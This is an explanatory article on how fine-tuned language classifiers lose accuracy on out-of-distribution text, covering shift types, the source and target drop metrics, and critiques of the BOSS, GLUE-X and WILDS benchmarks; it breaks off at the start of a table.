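# How fine-tuned language models hold up on data unlike their training data, across language tasks

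## What happens when a fine-tuned language model meets unfamiliar data?

A fine-tuned language model is a neural network trained first on a large body of ordinary text and then on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Developers usually test it on examples held back from the same labelled dataset, where it tends to do well. It often makes more mistakes on text from another website, period or kind of writer, even though the task is the same. Researchers call test data from the same source as the training data in-distribution (ID) data. They call test data for the same task out-of-distribution (OOD) data if it differs from the training data in source, period, style or method of collection.

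Much larger models can now do many of these tasks from written instructions alone, but small classifiers trained for one task are still used. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025), OpenAI described using small, fast classifiers to pick out content on biology and self-harm, which a larger reasoning model then reviews. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still sort content better than the reasoning models in that release. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, gives practical reasons to use small models. A prompted model generates even a one-word label piece by piece, which takes time and money in a system that handles millions of texts a day. A company can also run a small open model on its own machines and keep control of both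 the data and the model version.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining, the first round of training, needs no human labels. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is the standard example of an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). Its developers split about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a blank marker, but replaced a tenth with random tokens and left another tenth unchanged, because the blank marker never appears in the text the model handles later. They also trained the network to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. The pretrained network produces a vector for each token that depends on the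 words around it.

To turn the encoder into a classifier, developers add one small layer. BERT's input always begins with a special marker, and the marker's final vector, C, stands for the whole text. In the smaller version of BERT, C has 768 numbers. For a task with three labels the new layer is a table of 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, which sits on top of about 110 million pretrained ones. Multiplying the table by C gives three scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, and the model converts them into probabilities:

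P(label 1 | text) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

and likewise for the other two labels. Fine-tuning then runs through the labelled examples in small batches. For each example it computes the loss, −log P(correct label), which is near zero when the model gives the right label a probability near one and grows as that probability shrinks. The procedure nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in the pretrained network as well as in the new layer. Devlin and colleagues needed only two to four passes over the data for most tasks, and at most an hour on a single specialised Google chip unit, starting from the pretrained model.

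A text-to-text model needs no added layer because it writes its answer as text. The best-known one is T5, from Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Its pretraining also consists of filling gaps. From the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the developers removed "for inviting" and "last", put a distinct placeholder in each gap, and trained the model to write the missing words. For fine-tuning, they put a short prefix naming the task before the input and trained the model to write the label, for instance the word "entailment". Both stages train the model to make the correct next token more probable. The design doesn't restrict the model to the permitted labels. It could in principle answer "hamburger", which Raffel and colleagues would have counted as wrong, though none of their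 trained models did this.

### Five tasks and their scores

Most of the evidence on how fine-tuned models perform on unfamiliar data comes from five tasks. Sentiment analysis sorts text by the opinion it expresses. Toxicity detection flags abusive or hateful comments. Natural language inference (NLI) labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Named entity recognition (NER) finds names in text and sorts them by type. Extractive question answering answers a question with a stretch of words copied from a given passage.

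| Task | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | "I like this movie." | positive |
| Toxicity detection | "Nobody wants you here, you idiot." | toxic |
| NLI | Premise: "I hate pigeons." Hypothesis: "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." | entailment |
| NER | "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad." | U.N.: organisation; Ekeus: person; Baghdad: location |
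| Extractive question answering | A passage on rain and snow with the words "falls under gravity", and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" | gravity |

The NER sentence comes from *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder), which presents a collection of 1996 Reuters news stories that became a standard training set. The question about precipitation comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs.

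Sentiment, toxicity and NLI need one label for the whole input, so the classifier described above fits them directly. For NER, the added layer labels each token using that token's vector instead of C. For question answering, Devlin and colleagues added two vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. If Tᵢ is the vector of token i, the span from token i to token j has the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ. The model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start.

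Accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly. It can flatter a model when one label is rare. Take 1,000 comments of which 50 are toxic, and a classifier that flags 40 comments, 30 of them rightly. It has made 30 errors (10 false alarms and 20 misses), so its accuracy is 97%. Precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, is 30/40 = 75%. Recall, the share of toxic comments that it caught, is 30/50 = 60%. F1 combines the two:

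F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here gives about 67%. When a task has several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and report the plain average, called macro F1, so that rare labels weigh as much as common ones.

In NER, precision and recall count whole entities, and Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder accept only exact matches. A model that marks "U.N. official" as the organisation, instead of "U.N.", has therefore produced one wrong entity and missed one right one. In question answering, exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after removing punctuation and articles. F1 is more lenient and measures the overlap in words. If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model returns "movement of the monsoon trough", the answer scores zero on exact match. Its F1 is about 67%, because two of its four words, not counting "the", are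 right and no reference word is missing. F1 therefore measures different things in question answering and toxicity, so a five-point fall in one is hard to compare with a five-point fall in the other.

### What can change between two datasets

A domain is, loosely, a body of text with its own topic, genre or style. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally as a joint distribution P(X,Y) over inputs X and labels Y, which describes how likely each pairing of a text with a label is. A domain shift occurs when the source domain, where the training data come from, and the target domain, where the model has to work, have different joint distributions.

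The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factors as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), and each factor can change. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use these factors to sort out the terminology, because different researchers had given the same change different names.

**The inputs change.** Suppose a model trained on book reviews is given reviews of blenders. Words like "gripping" give way to words like "leaks", so P(X) is different, but a reader would label any given review the same way in both settings, so P(Y|X) is unchanged. This is usually called covariate shift. The model can make errors even though the rule to learn is the same, because training only pushes it towards the right rule on the kind of text in the training set, and its behaviour on blender reviews has not been tested or corrected.

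**The label frequencies change.** In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label, P(X|Y), does not. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when more people have a disease but its symptoms stay the same. The same cough is then more likely to mean the disease. The same thing can happen to a text classifier. Suppose a phrase is nine times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. On a forum where 10% of comments are toxic, a comment with that phrase is toxic with probability 0.1 × 9 / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 50%. On a forum where 1% are toxic, the probability is about 8%. A model that learned the first forum's rate will flag far too many comments on the second, even if it has correctly learned how strongly the phrase is associated with toxicity.

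**The meaning of a label changes.** The same text can call for different labels in different datasets, so P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the text, itself differs. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of work on natural language processing, gives the example "It doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The same thing happens when two teams of annotators disagree about what counts as toxic. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift, but Hupkes and colleagues, confusingly, call it label shift. If two datasets attach opposite labels to identical text, a model that sees only the text must get one of them wrong. In the software and mascara example, telling the model which product the review is about removes the conflict.

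Real datasets rarely differ in only one of these respects. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where two factors change together because they considered such cases rarer and, at the time, too hard to solve. That looks optimistic for language, because Hupkes and colleagues note that a change of textual domain, which researchers usually treat as a change in the inputs alone, often alters what the labels mean as well. A lower score on new data is therefore not enough to identify which change caused it, and different changes need different remedies. For example, a model can be corrected for a new toxicity rate without learning any new language, but the same correction won't help it with unfamiliar slang.

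Recognising that an input is unfamiliar is a different ability from answering it correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) treats recognising unfamiliar inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, with its own measures of success.

### Natural shifts, challenge sets and shortcuts

How the new data came about also matters. A natural shift is a difference between datasets that arises without anyone trying to make the model fail, as when a classifier trained on product reviews is used on airline reviews. A challenge set is a test set that someone built or selected to be hard for existing models, often by writing examples that break a rule of thumb the models seem to follow. Some tests fall between the two because they divide natural text in an artificial way, for instance by putting all the long sentences from an ordinary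 collection in the test half.

A challenge set can expose a particular weakness, but its examples may be much rarer in ordinary use and harder for any model, even one trained on similar material. Calderon and colleagues therefore treat challenge sets as diagnostic tools and measure robustness on natural shifts. They compare a model's score on new data with its score on data from its training domain (the source drop) and with the score of a model trained on the new domain (the target drop).

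Many challenge sets test for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in the task generally. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy experiment on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes were moved to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. A network using any of these rules would score well on test pictures that follow the same pattern as the training pictures, so its score would not show which rule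 it had learned.

Fine-tuning on text rewards any pattern that lowers the average loss, including patterns that only happen to match the label in the training data. In "I like this movie", the word "like" should decide the label, but if most training reviews that mention movies are favourable, "movie" will also help predict it. When a question asks for a date and the passage contains only one, a model can pick out that date without connecting it to the rest of the question. In natural language inference (NLI) data, negation in the hypothesis can predict the label "contradiction". Hupkes and colleagues cite a more harmful case, in which toxicity classifiers gave high scores to the sentence "I am a gay man" because "gay" appeared so often in the abusive comments in their training data.

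Collecting more data does not reliably remove shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases. For example, if a model learned a shortcut from one forum's comments, another million comments from that forum would mostly repeat the same pattern.

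## How is the loss measured?

The simplest measure of the loss is the source drop, the fall in a model's score from its own dataset to the new one. But a score can fall because the model handles unfamiliar text badly or because the new texts are harder for any model to label, and the source drop does not separate these causes. Researchers have not settled on a standard remedy. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, concluded that some existing ways of measuring robustness need reassessment.

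### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues compute the source drop and the target drop from three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain. ST is the score of the same model on the target domain. TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain. Three differences follow:

- source drop: SD = SS − ST
- target drop: TD = TT − ST
- in-domain difference: IDD = SS − TT

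Adding and subtracting TT in the first line gives SD = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT), so SD = TD + IDD. The source drop (SD) compares one model's scores on two test sets, while the target drop (TD) compares models with different training data on the same test set. The in-domain difference (IDD) is roughly how much harder the target domain is, based on how well models do on each domain when trained on it.

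In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. Models trained on B and C score 80 and 70 on their own domains. The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15 in both cases, so by that measure alone the two shifts look equally damaging. The target drop is 80 − 75 = 5 for B and 70 − 75 = −5 for C. On B, 5 points of the loss come from training on the wrong domain and 10 from B being harder. On C, the model trained on A scores higher than the one trained on C, so the whole loss reflects a harder domain.

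The table below extends the example with invented scores for the other four directions.

| Trained on → tested on | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A → C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| B → A | 80 | 82 | 90 | −2 | 8 |
| B → C | 80 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 2 |
| C → A | 70 | 78 | 90 | −8 | 12 |
| C → B | 70 | 81 | 80 | −11 | −1 |

The signs of the two drops give four scenarios. When both are positive, as from A to B, the model does worse than it did on its source data and worse than a model trained on the target, so labelled target data would help. When only the source drop is positive, as from A to C, the score falls, but retraining on the target data would not raise it. When only the target drop is positive, as from C to A, the loss is easy to miss because the score rises by 8 points, even though a model trained on A would score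 12 points higher still. When both are negative, as from C to B, there is no loss by either measure.

For any two domains, the source drops in the two directions have the same sum as the target drops, because both sums equal the two in-domain scores minus the two transfer scores. Between A and B, the source drops are 15 and −2 and the target drops are 5 and 8, so both pairs sum to 13. The average source drop therefore equals the average target drop when every pair of domains is counted in both directions (3.5 points in the table). The difference between in-domain scores cancels out, since it is +10 from A to B and −10 from B to A.

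The in-domain differences don't cancel out when a study trains on one dataset and tests on several others. If the test datasets are harder than the training set, the average source drop exceeds the average target drop by the average in-domain difference. The source drop can also mislead about any single shift. Calderon and colleagues examined more than 14,000 shifts and found that a move to a harder domain often explained a large source drop.

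Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had already made a similar argument in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. In one of their tasks, models train on photographs of European wheat fields and are tested on finding the heads of wheat plants in North American ones. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to pick out. If the test fields are the dense ones, accuracy there will be lower even for a model trained on them, and the source drop will overstate the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues accept the source drop where a dataset has many domains split at random between training and test, as with their collection of code from GitHub repositories. Neither set should then be much harder than the other.

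The target drop can also mislead, because TT depends on the number of target training examples and how carefully people labelled them, as well as on how hard the domain is. In the example, domain C might be hard, or its training set might be small and poorly labelled. A small target drop can therefore mean that the transferred model is good or that the model trained on the target domain is poor. Koh and colleagues say that a fair comparison needs training sets of the same size.

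### Relative drop and what to compare it with

A ten-point fall matters more to a model that started at 60 than to one that started at 95, so some researchers report the relative drop, which is the source drop divided by the in-distribution score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, use it to rank models, under the name "decreased ratio". They kept the training data of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and added test data from other sources. An encoder called ELECTRA-large averaged 89.18 on the original tests and 74.62 on the new ones, which gives

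relative drop = (89.18 − 74.62) / 89.18 = 16.3%

This was the smallest relative drop among the fine-tuned models they ranked.

The relative drop has the same problem with hard test sets as the source drop. It also treats zero as the bottom of the scale, although a model that has learned nothing useful rarely scores zero. Suppose a test has two equally common labels, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. If one model falls from 90% to 81% and another from 60% to 54%, both have a relative drop of 10%, but the first has lost 9 of its 40 points above 50%, while the second has lost 6 of its 10.

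The constant-answer score can also differ between the two test sets. For example, a toxicity classifier might score 90% on a balanced set of comments and 85% on a forum where 90% of the comments are harmless. Its relative drop of under 6% makes it look robust, but a program that called every comment harmless would score 90% on that forum. The drop in score can also overstate the loss. A classifier that goes from 95% on the forum to 80% on the balanced set has lost 15 points, but its lead over the constant answer has grown from 5 points to 30. A reader needs the constant-answer score for both test sets to tell these cases apart.

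An average loss over several tasks can depend heavily on how one of them is scored. GLUE-X scores its task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical with the Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels on which a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. ELECTRA-large's score on this task fell from 74.33 to 37.85, nearly a third of its total loss over eight tasks. Some of that is probably due to the scale, because accuracy on a two-label task has much less room to fall before it reaches the score of a constant answer.

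Human scores under the same shift help show how hard the new data is. Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then asked them to label 1,000 examples from each new one. They averaged 87.10 on familiar data and 80.14 on the new data, a relative drop of about 8%. This suggests that a good part of the models' loss comes from test sets that are harder or whose labels follow different conventions. A model can still outscore these annotators if it is trained on thousands of examples from the new dataset, because it can learn labelling habits that annotators can't learn from a few examples of another dataset.

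A reported drop can also be either in points or a percentage of the starting score, so it helps to check which. GLUE-X compares ELECTRA-large with GPT-3, a much larger model that answered from examples in its prompt, and lists drops of 21.87 for ELECTRA-large and 11.51 for GPT-3. GPT-3's drop is in points, while ELECTRA-large's is a relative drop calculated from an average that is five points too low. Recomputing both from the scores on each task gives relative drops of about 16% for ELECTRA-large and 15% for GPT-3, so most of the apparent difference disappears.

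### Measuring with few target labels

The target drop's main practical drawback is that it requires enough labelled target data to train a second model. A company moving a classifier to a new market often lacks that data, and would probably train on it if it were available. The source drop needs only a labelled test sample. With 400 randomly chosen examples, a measured accuracy of 75% is uncertain by about 4 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a 15-point drop but not a 3-point one.

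For that company, the source drop is how far performance will fall below the score the developer reported. The target drop estimates how much performance would improve if the company paid for labels and trained on the new domain.

None of the ten datasets in WILDS had enough target data to measure a full target drop. Where they could, Koh and colleagues instead replaced part of the source training data with target examples, keeping the total about the same, and tested on the target. On the wheat photographs, the model trained on mixed data scored 63.3% and the one trained only on the source scored 49.6%. Both were tested on North American fields, so a difference in test difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point gap. If anything, the gap understates the loss, since the mixed model had to learn both domains at once.

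For toxic comments and Amazon reviews, the individual groups were too small even for this. Koh and colleagues instead compared average accuracy with accuracy on the groups where the model did worst. This comparison doesn't control for how difficult each group is. They also chose datasets with large drops and left out others with small ones. WILDS is therefore useful for testing remedies but poor evidence of how often a shift seriously reduces accuracy.

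A labelled test sample can do more than give one number. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a drop into parts that call for different remedies. In their example, a model that predicts from census data whether people have jobs scores 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They first train a second classifier to guess which state a record comes from. Records that it can't confidently place are common in both states, and giving these more weight produces a shared population on which to compare the two. The total increase in error is then the sum of three steps:

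1. The error on the shared population minus the error on West Virginia's own population, both with West Virginia's outcomes. This is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people whom the model already found difficult. Reweighting the training data may help.
2. The error with Maryland's outcomes minus the error with West Virginia's, both on the shared population. This is large if similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states. The remedy may be new labels, or extra information about each person.
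3. The error on Maryland's own population minus the error on the shared population, both with Maryland's outcomes. This is large if the model does badly on people who were rare in its training data. Collecting more examples of them should help.

The intermediate errors cancel when the steps are added, leaving the full 9-point difference. The second step measures the effect of a change in what the label means for the same input. Neither the source drop nor the target drop can separate this effect from other causes. Cai and colleagues demonstrated the method on census tables and satellite images, and text may be harder. A classifier can often tell book reviews from blender reviews by their vocabulary alone, which would leave few shared examples to compare. The method can also use features extracted from the input instead of the input itself, which might ease the problem.

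### Predicting the loss without labels

With no target labels at all, researchers can still measure how different the texts are and use that to guess the loss. A divergence is a number for how far apart two distributions are. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is often computed from word frequencies. If P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of word w in the two domains, and M(w) is the average of the two, then

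JS = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

where the sums run over the vocabulary. The result is 0 if both domains use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

In *Domain Divergences*, Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on one domain at a time and measured how far its score fell on other domains. They compared these drops with 12 measures of the difference between domains, over about 130 pairs. The drop's correlation with Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.71 for sentiment analysis, 0.48 for named-entity recognition and 0.41 for part-of-speech tagging. Measures based on the model's own vectors correlated slightly better on the last two tasks, and no single measure was best on all three. Cosine distance, a popular choice, had almost no correlation with the drop in sentiment analysis. The sentiment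 results come from only five domains, four of product reviews and one of film reviews, so a single unusual domain could have a large effect on the 0.71 figure. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also warn that other differences between domains, such as label frequencies, may confound the relationship.

Divergence can be a better guide to the target drop than these figures suggest. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it can't show which domain is harder. Because the source and target drops have the same sum over the two directions, the divergence has the same covariance with both over a full set of pairs. A correlation is the covariance divided by the spread of each quantity, so the divergence correlates more strongly with whichever drop varies less. In the table of A, B and C, the target drops vary about half as much as the source drops. Any symmetric divergence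 that correlates with the drops at all would therefore correlate about twice as strongly with the target drop. In real data, too, the correlation with the target drop would be stronger whenever differences in difficulty make source drops vary more.

A newer approach trains or prompts a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested it on offensive-language detection in tweets from 15 American places, mostly cities, and on sentiment in 15 categories of Amazon reviews. The second model predicted whether the classifier had labelled each text correctly, and the estimated accuracy was the share of texts predicted to be labelled correctly. The researchers then compared the estimated and true rankings of the domains, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical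 orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For a fixed classifier, ranking domains by accuracy is the same as ranking them by source drop, so this method doesn't distinguish a hard domain from an unfamiliar one either.

On the tweets, two prompted language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, predicted errors best, with average rank correlations of about 0.63. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, reached 0.42. A "semantic drift" score, which Rammouz and colleagues computed from vectors of the label texts and not from word frequencies, reached 0.04. On the Amazon reviews, Gemma's correlation fell to about zero and Llama's to 0.39, slightly above the 0.35 of a simple linear model.

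Part of the reason is that accuracy varied less across domains. Its standard deviation was 1.5 points for Amazon and 2.8 for the tweets, and when scores are this close, a small error in the estimates changes their order. When Rammouz and colleagues artificially widened the differences, the correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. A developer could reasonably use such a predictor to decide which domain to label first, but would still need labels to measure the loss.

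## Which task families lose the most?

Published results conflict on which tasks lose the most. In a 2023 benchmark called BOSS, models fine-tuned for natural language inference (NLI) lost about 44 points on new datasets, more than models for any other task. In a benchmark that Calderon and colleagues published the same year, NLI models lost about 1.5 points, less than sentiment models did. The NLI models scored about 90 on familiar data in both benchmarks, so the disagreement comes mainly from the test data, and any ranking of tasks depends on how researchers chose that data.

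### Three benchmarks

GLUE-X (2022) adds 15 test datasets to eight of the GLUE tasks. Most are well-known datasets that use the same labels as the original task. For example, a sentiment model trained on film reviews is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian shopping site. Yang and colleagues made one test set themselves by turning questions from high-school English exams into about 304,000 grammatical and ungrammatical texts.

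Calderon and colleagues instead divided datasets into domains. Each of their seven tasks has five or six domains with equally large training sets, so every domain can serve as both source and target. For NLI, they used five genres from MNLI: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. For question answering, they had people sort the Wikipedia articles in SQuAD into six topics, such as history and technology. For sentiment, they used five categories of Amazon product reviews and a separate set of airline reviews.

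*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BOSS benchmark. It covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, NLI, named entity recognition (NER) and question answering, with one training dataset and three test datasets for each. Yuan and colleagues thought earlier tests were too easy to show whether new methods helped, and they criticised GLUE-X for choosing datasets by popularity. They wrote a protocol for finding harder datasets.

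### How BOSS picks its test sets

The code repository for BOSS, *ood nlp*, gives the protocol as a sequence of three steps.

1. Choose a large and varied training dataset, so that a model has a fair chance to learn the task.
2. Look for test datasets from other sources whose texts differ in meaning from the training data and from each other. Yuan and colleagues measured this with SimCSE, an encoder trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A similarity of 100 means that two datasets are the same by this measure.
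3. Fine-tune a model on the training dataset, test it on the remaining candidates, and prefer those on which it does worst.

For NLI, for example, Yuan and colleagues chose the training data from eight candidate datasets. They ruled out two because these had only two labels instead of three, two more because they were too small, and ANLI and WANLI because they consist mainly of deliberately difficult examples. Of the remaining two, they chose MNLI over SNLI, whose premises are image captions, because MNLI has more varied text, both written and spoken.

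Yuan and colleagues then dropped SNLI and a small dataset called CB as test sets because both were too similar to MNLI. A model trained on MNLI scored 76% to 78% on two of the five remaining candidates and 36% to 63% on the other three. They kept those three as test sets.

Yuan and colleagues did not apply the similarity rule evenly. They excluded SNLI, which has a similarity of 47 to MNLI, but kept WANLI, which has a similarity of 85. They excused the overlap because WANLI's developers had built it from MNLI. They made the same exception for two challenge sets, AdvQA and AdvCivil, which have similarities of 96 and 95 to their training data. People wrote AdvQA's questions to defeat models trained on SQuAD. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from the toxicity training source.

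In question answering, the similarity rule conflicted with the preference for low scores. SQuAD Shifts was the candidate least similar to SQuAD, with a similarity score of 43, but Yuan and colleagues left it out because a model trained on SQuAD still scored 89 on it.

### Scores on BOSS

The table gives the June 2023 results for standard fine-tuning, with no added robustness method. Scores are accuracy for NLI, sentiment and toxicity, and F1 for question answering and NER. The averages and drops are calculated from the published scores.

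| Task | Training dataset | New datasets | Average on new data | Source drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | MNLI 89.4 | ANLI 36.2, ContractNLI 37.1, WANLI 63.3 | 45.5 | 43.9 | 49% |
| Question answering | SQuAD 93.1 | AdvQA 51.2, NewsQA 63.8, SearchQA 37.5 | 50.8 | 42.3 | 45% |
| Sentiment | Amazon 90.9 | Dynasent 47.4, SemEval 49.9, SST 75.2 | 57.5 | 33.5 | 37% |
| NER | Few-NERD 79.9 | CoNLL 69.1, E-NER 48.0, WNUT 45.5 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 32% |
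| Toxicity | Civil Comments 87.2 | AdvCivil 57.5, Implicit Hate 63.8, ToxiGen 68.8 | 63.4 | 23.8 | 27% |

The June 2023 version is inconsistent about which model sizes produced the scores. Its main text attributes them to T5-base for four of the tasks and to the encoder DeBERTa-base for NER, but captions in its appendix attribute the same scores to the large sizes of these models.

There are also two sets of toxicity scores. The table above shows a drop of 24 points, but its toxicity scores match those for a different training method to the last digit, which suggests a copying error somewhere. In the comparison with prompted models, the fine-tuned model scores 88.6 on Civil Comments and 50.7, 62.3 and 65.7 on the new datasets, an average drop of 29 points. That larger drop would move toxicity above NER in the ranking.

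A larger problem is that the mix of labels changes between datasets. Yuan and colleagues balanced the labels in the Amazon training data, but their description suggests that they didn't balance the test data. They also prompted T5-3B, a larger T5 model, without fine-tuning it on the task. It scored 84.6% on the Amazon test and 34%, 34% and 38% on the three new sentiment datasets. A model that answered "positive" nearly every time would get similar scores if about 85% of the Amazon test reviews were positive and the labels in the other datasets were roughly balanced.

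If so, the fine-tuned model beat a baseline that always gives the same answer by only 6 points on Amazon, and by 14 to 37 points on the new data. The larger margin doesn't mean the model handled the new data better. Neutral texts are often the hardest to classify, and a test set that is 85% positive contains few of them. Part of the 33-point drop in sentiment is therefore probably due to the larger share of hard labels in the new data.

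The toxicity scores have a similar flaw. Of two other prompted models, T0-3B scored 11% on Civil Comments and 81% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, given a few examples, scored 90% and 20%. T0-3B probably called nearly every comment toxic, and LLaMA-7B probably called nearly every comment harmless. If so, always answering "harmless" would score about 90% on Civil Comments, which is more than the fine-tuned model scored there, even though it was trained on data from that source.

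The loss in NLI looks worse when the scores are compared with those of a constant answer. T5-3B appears to have given one label throughout, which was enough for 34% on ANLI and 46% on ContractNLI. The fine-tuned model scored 36% and 37%, so it barely beat a constant answer on ANLI and did worse than one on ContractNLI. In question answering and NER, a constant answer scores close to zero. Question answering dropped 42 points, nearly as much as NLI, but the model kept more than half of its original score.

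### What selecting on failure does to the averages

If a model loses 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 points on a task's six possible test sets, its average loss is 20 points, but a benchmark made of the three worst sets would show an average loss of 30. Choosing the worst sets also favours datasets with mislabelled examples or a different definition of the labels, because these lower a model's score just as a real weakness would.

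Yuan and colleagues published scores for the datasets they rejected, so we can estimate the effect. The table below gives average source drops for the same fine-tuned models on four of the tasks.

| Task | Selected datasets | Rejected datasets | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 43.9 | 13.4 | 26.5 |
| Question answering | 42.3 | 17.9 | 28.4 |
| NER | 25.7 | 13.3 | 22.6 |
| Toxicity | 23.8 | 8.2 | 14.9 |

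Selecting among the candidate test sets raised the measured loss by about 17 points for NLI but only 3 for NER. Yuan and colleagues had four candidates for NER and rejected one, CrossNER, because it comes from Wikipedia, like the training data. With all candidates included, question answering has the largest loss, followed by NLI, and the gap between NLI and NER shrinks from 18 points to 4.

The choice of datasets skews these wider averages too, since Yuan and colleagues started with datasets that researchers already used, many of them because models did poorly on them. Two of the rejected NLI datasets have only two labels, which makes a high score easier to get.

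BOSS was designed to leave room for better methods to show an improvement, and it suits that purpose. But it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a developer should expect to lose on ordinary new text. Later work does not always make this distinction. For example, the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists BOSS among tests of natural shifts, even though it describes one of the BOSS datasets, Dynasent, as the product of adversarial methods.

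### Losses under natural shifts

The table below gives Calderon and colleagues' results for two encoders, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, on the four tasks they scored with F1. The fourth task, aspect-based sentiment analysis, concerns a review's opinion of each feature it mentions, such as a laptop's battery or a restaurant's service.

| Task | Average drop, RoBERTa | Average drop, DeBERTa | Worst target drop, RoBERTa | Worst target drop, DeBERTa |
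|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment | 23.9 | 21.8 | 32.4 | 34.5 |
| Sentiment | 3.0 | 2.1 | 19.8 | 10.3 |
| NLI | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Question answering | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Differences in difficulty cancel out in these average drops. Calderon and colleagues also tested three tasks in which models write questions, summaries or review titles. The average drops on these tasks were between 0 and 1.3 points, but the score measures how similar the output is in meaning to a reference text, so it can't be compared directly with F1.

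The gap between the two sentiment tasks is far larger than the gap between sentiment and NLI. Training set size may explain part of the first gap, since the aspect-based models had about 2,000 examples per domain and the ordinary sentiment models had 10,000. The features that people discuss also depend on the product. A training set of restaurant reviews has many opinions about waiters and none about keyboards, whereas words such as "terrible" mean much the same for both.

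Overall differences in vocabulary don't explain the order. The NLI genres were the furthest apart of the four tasks, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.32. The ordinary sentiment domains were the closest, at 0.23, yet sentiment models lost more than NLI models.

The causes of the drop between two domains also vary by task. Differences in difficulty between the domains accounted for 83% of the variation in source drops in NLI and 75% in question answering. When an NLI model lost several points on a new genre, a model trained on that genre usually did little better on it. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 34% of the variation in sentiment and 27% in aspect-based sentiment, so more of the variation in those tasks came from how well a model transferred from one domain to another.

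### GLUE-X and its human baseline

GLUE-X has no NER or toxicity task, but it reports how well people did on the same new data. The table shows the results for ELECTRA-large, the best model overall in GLUE-X. Most scores are accuracy, F1 or an average of the two, but those for sentence similarity and grammar are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task (GLUE name) | New test data | Original data | New data | Source drop | People on new data |
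|---|---|---|---|---|---|
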